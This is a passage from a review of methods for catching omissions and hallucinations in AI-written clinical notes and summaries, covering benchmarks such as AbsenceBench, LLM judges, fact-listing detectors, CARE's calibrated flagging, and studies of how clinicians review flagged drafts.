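*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest form of the problem. The researchers deleted about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and GitHub code changes, then gave language models both versions and asked which lines were missing. A short program could do this task perfectly. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71%, and GPT-4o scored 42%. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deleting any, the three models they tried scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code changes.

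Language models may miss deleted lines because of attention, the mechanism by which they draw on other parts of their input. A model can attend to an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no position to attend to. Researchers tested this explanation by putting a "missing line" marker in each gap, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score from 67% to 83% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%. The markers also showed the models where to look, so the gain supports the explanation without proving it. A filter could leave such markers where it deletes text, but an omission in the original draft has to be found before anyone can mark it.

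Newer models do much better on part of the test. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet scored about 99% on poems and 100% on number sequences. On code changes, the model scored only 23% or 45%, depending on which of two programs ran the test. It listed an average of 26 or 13 lines per example as missing, again depending on the program, when fewer than four were missing.

Deleted lines are also easier to find than facts missing from a clinical note, because a note rewords the conversation and is supposed to leave much of it out.

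### Notes with one known error

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this harder case by giving language-model judges a transcript and a note and asking them to report any problems. The researchers work at Composo, which builds evaluation tools of this kind, and they recommend their own methods. They released the benchmark, the prompts and the judgements on it.

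They needed notes in which a particular fact was certainly missing. They couldn't use clinicians' own notes as a standard of completeness, because a strict audit by a language model found that all 98 they examined differed materially from their transcripts, in 7 to 11 places on average. They therefore built the test notes from simulated and acted appointments:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing a note, and three further model checks audited the list.
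2. A model corrected the clinician's note against the transcript and the list, which gave a clean note.
3. A model found every place where the clean note stated each fact. About a third of the facts appeared more than once.
4. A program deleted the chosen fact, and a model tidied the grammar where necessary.
5. Two models from different families checked that the fact was gone, that no other fact had disappeared with it and that the note still read naturally. A third check settled disagreements.

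The last step rejected 55 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely. The most common reasons were that a trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. In other pairs, the researchers deliberately removed only the main statement of a fact and left a trace elsewhere.

The benchmark has 500 pairs, each a clean note and a copy with one error. In 298 copies a fact is missing, and in 202 a statement has been added or altered. The main tests used 495 pairs, with 112 different clean notes among them. Some of the omissions and all the added or altered statements came from an earlier build that used a different procedure. Leaving out the earlier omissions slightly widened the difference between the two kinds of error.

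### Comparing two notes and judging one

Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices: whether the judge checked support alone or also completeness, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it did this once or eight times.

One of the two measures used for each design is *paired discrimination*, the share of pairs in which the judge scores the faulty note lower than the clean version, with ties counting as half. A judge that can't tell the notes apart gets 50%. For example, one design scored the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%, which comes to 58.5%.

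In real use, a note has no clean twin, so for the second measure the judge assesses each note on its own. The measure compares how often the judge flags notes with an omission to how often it flags clean notes. A judge can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. If an omission lowers a note's score from 8.6 to 8.4, comparing the twins reveals it. But if clean notes on other patients score anywhere from 7 to 9, no threshold will separate the notes with omissions from the clean ones.

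The table shows four of the eight designs.

| Judge design | Added or altered content, paired | Omissions, paired | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, once | 88% | 50% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, score, eight times | 94% | 58% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, eight times | 87% | 59% | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 94% | 63% | 8.3% | 6.5% |

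Across all eight, paired discrimination was 79% to 94% on added or altered content and 50% to 63% on omissions. On single notes, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than clean notes while keeping false alarms to 10% or less.

These judges all used the same GPT-family model with reasoning turned off. Two of the designs were also tested with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their paired discrimination was 95% to 96% on added or altered content and 55% to 68% on omissions. But one of the two, which gave a single score for support and completeness, flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and only 2.1% of clean ones. So a plain judge can find some omissions in single notes if the model is good enough. Reasoning can't be turned off completely in Gemini, which may have helped.

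### Why changing the prompt didn't help

Asking the judge to check completeness made it more likely to flag any text. The clearest evidence comes from 300 medical texts in which doctors had labelled errors, none of which were omissions. The request raised the share of faulty texts flagged from 88% to 97%, but also the share of correct texts flagged from 53% to 73%. AUROC stayed at about 80%, so the request acted like a stricter threshold.

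Asking for a score instead of a yes or no lowered both rates. Combining eight answers raised paired discrimination on omissions by less than 4 points on average. As with repeated sampling, combining answers doesn't help when the judge misses the same gap every time.

Composo's own judge came with an instruction not to count omissions as errors. Deleting this instruction didn't help, but replacing it with a request to report clinically significant omissions raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6%. The false alarm rate on clean notes stayed at 12.1%.

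Fox and colleagues also used GEPA, a program that tests a prompt, has a language model study the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the versions that score better. The best rewrite of a prompt for checking individual facts gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the 20 appointments used to select it, but lost 2.3 points on 47 new ones. A rewrite of the best plain judge's prompt gained only 0.4 points on the new appointments.

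None of these changes gave the judge a particular fact to look for. A prompt from an earlier GEPA run did, by telling the judge to list the transcript's facts and check each one. But that run tested its prompts with reasoning off and a short limit on answer length, so the judge had no room to follow the instruction.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) uses a list of separate checks to measure how much a model leaves out when it summarises a patient's own account of an illness. GPT-4 lists the facts in the conversation, marks those missing from the summary, and rates each missing fact as critical (1 point), important (0.5) or other (0.1).

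A fact that seems minor may be the only evidence for a particular diagnosis. GPT-4 therefore also lists possible diagnoses and groups the facts that point to the same underlying process. If a group has *n* facts, each gets a uniqueness score of 1/*n*. The penalty for leaving a fact out is

penalty = the larger of its importance and its highest uniqueness score

and the summary's total is the sum of its penalties. In the paper's example, a patient's love of iceberg lettuce is normally trivial, but it could be critical if the doctor suspects a *Listeria* infection.

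Three doctors checked 330 of GPT-4's decisions. They agreed with 80% of its verdicts on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of its importance ratings, although they saw each rating before giving their own. The method is strict and counts "severe pain" as missing if the summary mentions only "pain". The study used the method to compare summarising models, so it didn't measure how often the method would wrongly flag a complete note.

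Fox and colleagues turned the same idea into a detector that checks one note at a time:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 on average.
2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge decides whether each fact is fully present in the note, partly present or absent.
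4. A further check looks again for the facts judged absent.
5. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

In the example note, the list would include the penicillin allergy. If the second model graded it as critical, the system would flag the note and name the allergy as the missing fact.

The last step matters because one missing fact in about 38 barely changes a note's average. Clean notes contained 95.3% of their listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On a held-out set of 131 omissions, a threshold on this percentage caught 7.6% with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Flagging every note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers devised this rule after seeing the held-out results, but it did at least as well on the benchmark's other omissions.

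Giving a plain judge the list of facts, while still asking for a single score, raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 57% to 63%. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact gave 79%, so about a third of the improvement came from having the list and the rest from checking each fact separately. Letting the plain judge reason at length without the list raised its result to 67%.

#### Two versions of the method

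The second version uses the prompt that GEPA found earlier, this time with reasoning turned on. The model lists and checks the facts in one call and scores the note from 0 to 10. The system flags any note that scores below 10. For this version, the table shows results from a majority vote of three runs.

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
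| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Added or altered content, paired | 66% | 98% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation from the transcript | A score |

If 200 of 1,000 notes had an omission like those in the benchmark, the separate steps would flag about 49 of them and 22 of the 800 clean notes. The single prompt would flag about 74 of the notes with omissions and 50 of the clean ones. A reviewer could check the flags from the separate steps faster, because each comes with a fact to look for, while a flag from the single prompt requires rereading the note against the transcript.

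Either version is hard to adjust. If the separate steps also flagged notes for missing "supporting" facts, they would catch 59% of omissions but flag 36% of clean notes. If the single prompt flagged only notes scoring below 9, it would catch just 14% of omissions. The separate steps are also poor at detecting invented content, because adding a false statement doesn't remove any fact on the list. A system that uses them needs another check for hallucinations.

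The benchmark may favour both versions because its construction also began with a list of facts from the transcript. Fox and colleagues point out that a simpler fact-listing method with its own prompts reached similar paired discrimination. A doctor who co-wrote the paper also reviewed ten notes on which the separate steps and the best plain judge disagreed, without knowing which method had given which verdict, and agreed with the separate steps every time. But in a blind review of ten missing facts that had triggered flags, the doctor rated only one as critical at first, and six after a second look with more context. No independent clinicians have confirmed that the benchmark's omissions are faults in a note rather than details that a concise note could leave out.

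With Gemini as the judge, the advantage over a plain judge was smaller. On the held-out notes, the separate steps caught 22.1% of omissions and a plain judge caught 16.5%, both with 2.1% false alarms.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both versions fail when a note omits the main statement of a fact but mentions the fact elsewhere. Suppose penicillin is missing from a note's allergy list, but the plan section mentions that the doctor avoided it because of an allergy. A check that searches the whole note would find the allergy, but a pharmacist who reads only the allergy list would miss it.

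The benchmark's main tests include 57 such cases. The separate steps flagged none of them. The single prompt flagged four (7%), about the same as its false-alarm rate, but it flagged 53% of the notes that left out a fact completely.

Whether these notes are faulty is debatable, because a careful reader can still find the fact. Fox and colleagues argue that its position matters. In 55 of the 61 cases in the whole benchmark, the surviving mention was under a different heading from the removed mention. But in 37 of the 61, it was in the assessment or plan, which a clinician is likely to read. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which would treat the problem as a misplaced fact, but they haven't tested this.

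### Notes from real products

The researchers also ran three judges on 261 notes written by three commercial scribe products, taken from a companion audit. The audit had confirmed an omission in 87 of the notes and found no errors in the other 174. The researchers kept each judge's threshold from the benchmark.

| Judge | Omissions flagged, benchmark | Clean notes flagged, benchmark | Omissions flagged, products | Notes without a known error flagged, products |
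|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plain judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The thresholds did not transfer from the benchmark to the product notes because real notes leave out more. The separate steps found an average of 2.0 facts missing from each product note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. The single prompt's rule relied on clean notes scoring exactly 10, but only 56% of the product notes with no known error scored 10. Some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the audit missed, so the last column gives upper limits on false alarms.

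When the researchers lowered the single prompt's threshold so that it flagged only scores below 8, its detection rate was 32.2% and its false-alarm rate was 5.2%. These figures may be optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold using the same notes. Before any adjustment, the false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three products, so a hospital would need to calibrate the prompt on notes from the product it uses. The researchers didn't adjust the separate steps, so those steps have no tested setting with an acceptable false-alarm rate on real notes. But when the separate steps flagged a note with a confirmed omission, they named the fact that the audit had found missing in 34 of 45 cases, judging by overlap in wording.

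### Evidence from other groups

Fox and colleagues cite independent results that agree with theirs. DeLucia and colleagues (2026), for example, found that language models did little better than chance at judging whether medical chatbot answers were complete, and that better prompts mainly shifted the threshold for calling an answer complete. Fox and colleagues also cite one result that seems to disagree. In a study of mental-health chatbots, Hussain and colleagues (2026) reported higher F1 scores for detecting omissions than hallucinations. F1 depends on how common each error is, so the two results may not conflict. Unlike the models, people don't seem to be worse at catching omissions than other errors. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether or not these were omissions.

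Other omission detectors differ mainly in how they decide what matters. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that Embed-KDECheck (2025) converts the source and summary into numerical representations and looks for parts of the source that the summary doesn't cover. This takes little computation but gives trivial and vital content the same weight. CARE (2026) has a language model rate the importance of every source sentence and calibrates its thresholds statistically.

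OmitEHR, developed at Stanford, learns which information is important from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used. Lin and colleagues took 5,000 hospital admissions with 2.9 million sentences of notes and had GPT-5 mini label whether the clinician's summary reflected each sentence. They then trained a small model to predict these labels. For a new admission, the small model picks the 100 sentences that a clinician is most likely to include. A language model then checks the AI-written summary for these sentences, and OmitEHR reports any that it doesn't cover as possible omissions.

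The researchers compared OmitEHR with a system in which GPT-5 mini rated importance instead. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suggestions from each system for 25 admissions, without knowing which system had made them. For each summary, at least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of OmitEHR's suggestions as omissions, compared with 3.3 of the other system's. OmitEHR cost $0.03 to $0.13 per summary and took less than 20 seconds.

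These figures can't be compared with Fox and colleagues' detection rates, because nobody listed all the omissions in the 25 summaries or tested the system on complete ones. The clinicians also read a short explanation by a language model with each suggestion, which may have made them more likely to agree. GPT-5 mini's labels agreed only moderately with clinicians' labels. OmitEHR learns from what clinicians wrote, so it may give a low rank to facts they routinely leave out, and missing facts were the most common fault Fox and colleagues found in clinicians' own notes.

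## Flagging statements for a human reviewer instead of deleting them

A system can leave the draft unchanged and mark the doubtful statements for a person to check. In the example note, the filter deleted all four claims it flagged, including the penicillin allergy and the smoking history. If it had highlighted them instead, the doctor could have kept those two, removed the invented "no shortness of breath" and changed "chest X-ray normal" to "chest X-ray ordered". An omission detector could also have marked the line in the transcript about the father's lung cancer.

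Flagging a correct statement by mistake takes some of the reviewer's time but removes nothing from the text. An error still survives if the reviewer ignores the flag or wrongly approves the statement. The wrong losartan dose would not have been flagged, and a doctor who saw flags elsewhere might have assumed that the dose had been checked.

### How CARE marks a summary

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a system for medical summaries that flags summary sentences the source may not support and source sentences the summary may have wrongly left out.

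The language model GPT-5 mini judges every sentence five times. It labels each summary sentence as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and the average is the support score. It scores each source sentence in the same way for importance and for how fully the summary covers it. For calibration, a larger model, GPT-5, labels the actual errors, using a human-written summary as a guide to what is important.

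For hallucinations, a summary counts as a failure if it contains at least one hallucinated sentence without a flag. CARE flags every sentence whose support score is at or below a threshold, and uses the lowest threshold for which

(calibration summaries that fail + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 86 calibration summaries and a target of 15%, up to 12 may fail. This is another form of the quantile rule from conformal filtering and gives the same kind of average guarantee, but the flagged sentences stay in the text.

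#### Two thresholds for omissions

An omission is a source sentence that is both important and missing from the summary, so CARE needs two thresholds. It marks a source sentence if its importance score reaches the first threshold and its non-coverage score (1 minus the coverage score) reaches the second. The loss for each document is

omissions left unmarked / all omissions

or zero if the document has none. Bedi and colleagues chose a fraction because a long hospital record can have dozens of omissions, and missing one of them shouldn't count as a complete failure.

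Calibrating the importance threshold alone and then adding the coverage test breaks the guarantee. Suppose a document has 20 omissions and the importance threshold misses three of them, or 15%. If the coverage test then hides four of the other 17, the system misses seven, or 35%. When Bedi and colleagues tried this, the system missed an average of 19% to 50% of omissions, depending on the dataset. Using importance alone preserves the guarantee, but it marks 1.1 to 2.3 times as many sentences as CARE because it includes important ones that the summary already covers.

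CARE therefore calibrates the two thresholds together:

1. It lists 441 pairs of thresholds, each running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.
2. It sorts the pairs by their sum before looking at any results, so the first pair marks the whole source and later pairs tend to mark less.
3. It tests each pair in turn for evidence that the average loss is within the target, and stops at the first pair that fails at the 5% significance level.
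4. Of the pairs that passed, it uses the one that marks the fewest sentences.

The procedure can approve a bad pair only if it approves the first bad pair on the list, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the chosen pair meets the target. With a 15% target, the test needs at least 19 calibration documents, even if none of them shows any loss. If there are fewer, CARE marks the entire source.

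### How much the reviewer has to read

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, using a 15% target for both kinds of error. The table shows averages over 100 random splits of the documents into calibration and test sets.

| Source and summary | Summary sentences flagged | Summaries with an unflagged hallucination | Source sentences marked | Omissions left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
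| Conversation to visit note | 3.7 (14%) | 12.2% | 15 (29%) | 5.7% |
| Hospital notes to account of the stay | 2.3 (14%) | 12.5% | 71 (62%) | 10.4% |
| X-ray findings to conclusion | 1.2 (24%) | 5.7% | 2 (26%) | 2.0% |
| Hospital notes to discharge summary | 8.1 (23%) | 12.8% | 236 (66%) | 9.1% |
| Research article to abstract | 1.0 (8%) | 6.8% | 122 (72%) | 7.4% |

Checking the flagged summary sentences takes little work. Based on the error rates and recall figures, between about a fifth and a half of them were hallucinations, so a filter that deleted them all would have removed one to four supported sentences for each hallucination.

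When flagging omissions in discharge summaries, CARE marked 236 of 358 source sentences on average. Clinicians who had tried an earlier version of the system spent about eight seconds per source sentence, including editing, so 236 sentences would take about half an hour. Most of the marked sentences aren't omissions. In a sample of 16 hospital stays, GPT-5 labelled only 15% of source sentences as omissions, while CARE marks about 62% on that task. Even with this much marked, 56% to 94% of the documents in the three long-document datasets had at least one unmarked omission, because CARE guarantees only that it marks a certain share of omissions.

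The reviewer's workload also depends on which models are used. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that can run on a hospital's own computers, met the hallucination target only by flagging every summary sentence. The reviewer would then have to check everything, much as a conformal filter can meet its target by returning empty answers. When GPT-5 mini was the judge but newer models wrote the summaries, the share of flagged sentences rose from 14% to between 37% and 62%, apparently because the judge rated more of their sentences as partly supported.

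#### Default thresholds and whole-summary rejection

Developers often use a detector with its default threshold of 0.5. Bedi and colleagues tested this default in seven combinations of detector and dataset. In five of them, 16% to 20% of summaries contained an unflagged hallucination, which exceeded the 15% target. A default can also be too strict. On X-ray reports, an entailment model met the target but flagged 58% of summary sentences, and calibration cut this to 40%. Without labelled examples, a developer can't tell whether the default is too lenient or too strict.

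They also compared CARE with rules that reject a whole summary if its lowest or average support score is too low. These rules can give the same guarantee, but they rejected 28% to 84% of all summaries, depending on the rule and dataset, and 6% to 73% of the summaries with no hallucination.

Deleting every flagged sentence can remove correct information. In a visit note for a patient with heart failure, CARE flagged six of the 33 sentences. Two were hallucinations, including a statement that a nurse would come in to review his medications. The other four were supported, and deleting them would have removed the advice to avoid salty food and the plan for a follow-up appointment. CARE also flagged six of the 38 turns in the conversation, including the note's only two omissions.

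#### Whose errors the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to errors as labelled by GPT-5. When two clinicians independently labelled 46 documents, CARE had flagged 88% of the sentences they considered hallucinated (73 of 83). On visit notes, it missed 7% of the omissions one clinician identified but 21% of those the other identified, because the two disagreed about what a short note should contain.

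GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini may also make the same mistakes. In a stress test, Bedi and colleagues removed hallucination labels from the calibration data, mainly from sentences that the judge had rated as supported. The share of discharge summaries with an unflagged hallucination rose to 27%. It reached 17.5% when they calibrated on short hospital records and tested on long ones. As with conformal filtering, a hospital needs to calibrate the system on its own documents.

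### What clinicians did with the marks

Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians, all co-authors, each review 25 visit notes or hospital summaries. CARE's marks were shown in 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random, and hidden in the other 38. The clinicians highlighted important source sentences that the summary lacked, then edited the summary.

| | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or marked by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
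| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The increase to 79.0% is less impressive than it looks, because the measure counts every omission that CARE marked, even if the clinician ignored the mark. CARE's marks alone covered 56.7% of omissions, and the clinicians found another 22.3%. The increase in omissions they highlighted themselves could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Without help, two of the clinicians found 70% and 63% of the omissions, while the third found 20%.

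The finished summaries were no more complete with CARE than without it. In the 70 that GPT-5 relabelled, editing had lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points in either case. Clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences when they had CARE, compared with 47% when they didn't. But within the CARE group they changed 51% of the flagged hallucinated sentences and 58% of the unflagged ones, so the flags don't explain the difference.

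The study used marks from an earlier version of the system, and GPT-5 labeled only 17.7% of the marked source sentences as omissions. The clinicians' own highlights were no more precise, at 15.2%. One clinician rewrote most of the summaries from scratch and so had little use for marks on the draft.

### Do reviewers catch errors?

Companies that sell AI scribes already depend on human review. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three such products, reports that the usual reassurance about errors is that a clinician signs every note. In the study mentioned earlier, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors correct AI drafts when nothing is highlighted. Twenty primary care doctors each reviewed 18 draft replies to patients, four of which contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission.

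PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each faulty draft, and only one dealt with all four. Another summary, Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), adds that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe. Fox and colleagues showed that automated judges are also weak at finding omissions, so the software may miss the same omissions as the doctor.

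Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, which may be easier to notice than a plausible invention. Clinicians also correct plausible details: *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they often changed names, doses and details of tests. But we can't tell from records of edits how many such errors they left in.

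Careful review can also use up the time that the draft was supposed to save. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases and changed only about 8% of the text. Their review time didn't fall, because they were responsible for the reports and still had to check everything. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, in which researchers concluded that editing an AI draft may take longer than writing the reply. Flags save time only if reviewers read the unflagged text less carefully, but then they could miss errors that weren't flagged.

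### What highlights do to readers

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) tested highlighting in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*. Twelve people read AI answers about fictional companies and took a short quiz on the facts. They had five minutes per answer and could click a button to open the source documents. Each person used four displays.

| Display | Quiz accuracy |
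|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences in one color | 84.4% |
| Separate colors for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colors with written explanations | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting helped, but the differences among them could be due to chance. Readers tended to rank the displays with more information as more useful, although the explanations brought no measured gain in accuracy. They also opened the sources less often when they had explanations, about 9 times per 20 answers compared with 12 for colors alone. This drop could also be due to chance, but some readers said the explanations let them answer immediately, which would be a problem if the explanation were wrong.

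The detector in this experiment was unusually good. It flagged all 104 sentences that contained inserted errors and only 19 of the 501 correct ones, so readers could safely trust the unflagged text. In a further test, Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels on half the answers. Readers' accuracy was 78.6% on those answers and 90.0% on the others. The two halves used different questions, which may explain part of the difference, but readers with misleading highlights did about as badly as readers had earlier without highlights.

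#### Links to evidence

An interface can also highlight the evidence for a statement. In *HoT* (2025), a model tags the key facts in a question and the matching words in its answer, so that a reader can see where each part came from. In a test, each of 63 students saw answers either with or without these highlights, and half the answers were wrong.

| | With highlights | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
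| Right verdict on correct answers | 84% | 79% |
| Right verdict on wrong answers | 55% | 72% |

The highlights made students faster and more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct. Based on these figures, students would judge more answers correctly with highlights than without if fewer than about a quarter of the answers were wrong. But a reviewer whose job is to catch errors would miss 45% of the wrong answers with highlights, compared with 28% without them. A link shows that the writer used a passage, but the reader still has to check that the passage supports the statement.

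Pointing out signs of possible error seems safer. In experiments described in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanations contained inconsistencies. The paper suggests that software could find and highlight such inconsistencies.

#### Text without a flag

*SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a detector of uncertain phrases, cautions that readers of a partly highlighted answer may assume the rest has been checked. This risk is greatest for errors that a model repeats in every sample.

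An experiment suggests that withholding an AI's prediction can mislead clinicians. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports on 259 clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. Wrong AI predictions made their decisions worse. Withholding those predictions improved overall accuracy, but clinicians then became more likely to undertreat patients who needed intervention. This happened only among clinicians who were new to AI. The experiment didn't involve text, so it is only an analogy for unflagged sentences.

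A false alarm can also lead a reviewer to reject a correct statement. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. If flags have even a fraction of this influence, some reviewers will delete correct statements because they were flagged, and flagging will still lose content.

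### When to flag and when to delete

The visit-note results allow a rough comparison of flagging and deleting. In 1,000 summary sentences, about 44 would be hallucinated, and CARE would flag 39 of these along with 98 supported sentences. Suppose a reviewer keeps every supported sentence but corrects only some of the flagged errors. The clinicians in the CARE study changed about half. The table leaves out any unflagged errors the reviewer might find.

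| What happens to flagged sentences | Hallucinations left | Supported sentences lost |
|---|---|---|
| The system deletes them | 5 | 98 |
| A reviewer corrects half the errors | 24 | 0 |
| A reviewer corrects 80% of the errors | 13 | 0 |

Deletion removes 19 more errors than the weaker reviewer but loses 98 supported sentences, or about five for each extra error. By the rule described earlier, deletion is better only if a false sentence does more than five times as much harm as a true one does good. Compared with the stronger reviewer, deletion loses about 12 supported sentences for each extra error. Both ratios would be lower if reviewers deleted correct sentences because they were flagged. The comparison also doesn't account for the reviewers' time.

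Flagging works best when the reviewer knows the answer or can find it quickly. The doctor who saw the woman with the cough would recognise at once that "spots" after penicillin belonged in the note as a possible allergy. Other readers can't check a flagged statement as easily. A colleague who wasn't at the appointment would need the transcript, and a member of the public reading a chatbot's answer may have no source to consult.

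Human review also adds less to a precise filter. The citation filter that Piccioli and colleagues tested removed few valid citations, so a person checking its decisions would mostly confirm them. The verifier that Mulakkayala and colleagues tested removed more supported claims than errors, so a reviewer could restore a lot of text. A system could use both approaches on the same document, deleting citations that a program can't find in the source and flagging sentences that need interpretation.

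## How clinical documentation systems are assessed

A hospital choosing between deletion and flagging needs to know how often AI-written notes contain errors and how much harm those errors could do. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences between models account for some of that range, but what researchers count and how strictly they judge it can change the rate just as much.

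### Errors per sentence

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured the lowest of these rates, 1.47%, in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. This is the rate used earlier to show how many supported sentences a filter removes when errors are rare. They had GPT-4 write notes from mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments, each testing a different prompt or workflow on 25 transcripts, which produced 450 notes.

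In one study, 50 doctors reviewed the generated notes. For each note, two doctors checked every sentence against the transcript and marked any clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
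| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

An error was classed as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. That is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more common that there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

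This is hard to see from the two percentages because they have different denominators. The omission rate divides by every sentence in the transcript, about 110 per consultation, and many of those don't belong in a note. More small talk would therefore lower the omission rate without making the note more complete.

Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations, and negations, which contradicted what someone had said, made up 30%. The rest got the context or the cause of something wrong. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that lists next steps for colleagues and patients.

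The 1.47% is an average over all the experiments and doesn't describe any one system. One unsuccessful experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Another used notes written by clinicians, and in a third the model revised a deliberately bad note.

Asgari and colleagues are all affiliated with Tortus AI, which sells an AI scribe, and their first prompts came from its product. The company's web page *CREOLA* promotes the framework. The company therefore had a commercial interest in low error rates, although the detailed counts also show which of its prompts failed.

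#### Grading the possible harm

Asgari and colleagues also graded how much harm the major errors could cause. They based the grades on protocols for certifying medical devices, which account for both the injury and the number of patients affected.

| Severity | If it affects one patient | If it affects several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | – | Death, permanent incapacity, or severe injury with slow recovery |
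| Major | Death, permanent incapacity, or severe injury with slow recovery | Severe injury with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma |
| Considerable | Severe injury with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma | Minor injury with slow recovery, or significant psychological trauma |
| Significant | Minor injury with slow recovery, or significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with quick recovery, or minor upset |
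| Minor | Minor injury with quick recovery, or minor upset | – |

"Major" therefore has two meanings in this work. A major hallucination could change someone's treatment, while harm of Major severity includes a patient's death.

Safety assessments of medical devices generally combine severity with likelihood, because ranking errors by their worst possible outcome alone would put too many near the top. Leaving a penicillin allergy out of a note could kill a patient, but only if someone later prescribes penicillin without asking about allergies and the patient reacts badly. The likelihood of harm also depends on whether the clinician notices the error before signing the note, so a wrong dose that looks plausible may be riskier than an obvious error that could do more harm.

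#### Prompts that traded one error for another

The table compares four of the experiments, each with 25 notes.

| Experiment | Method | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Structured prompt with a template | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 5 | Extract facts first, then write from them | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| 8 | New template and detailed style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
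| 11 | Fixed output fields and detailed style rules | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The style rules required the model to include every important negative finding, always state whether the patient had drug allergies, and keep any quantities. With an earlier prompt that had fixed fields but not these rules, the model made 61 major omissions.

Reducing omissions sometimes increased hallucinations. Compared with the company's original prompt, the prompt in experiment 8 led to fewer major and minor omissions but slightly more hallucinations, most of them minor. This may be because a model told to include negative findings has more chances to write "no fever" when nobody mentioned fever. Experiment 11 eliminated the major omissions that remained in experiment 8 but had one more major hallucination, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

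Extracting the facts first made both kinds of error much more common. This is surprising because listing the facts in a transcript is one of the better ways to detect omissions. The errors may have increased because the model in experiment 5 wrote the note from the extracted facts, so anything missing or wrong in that list could carry over.

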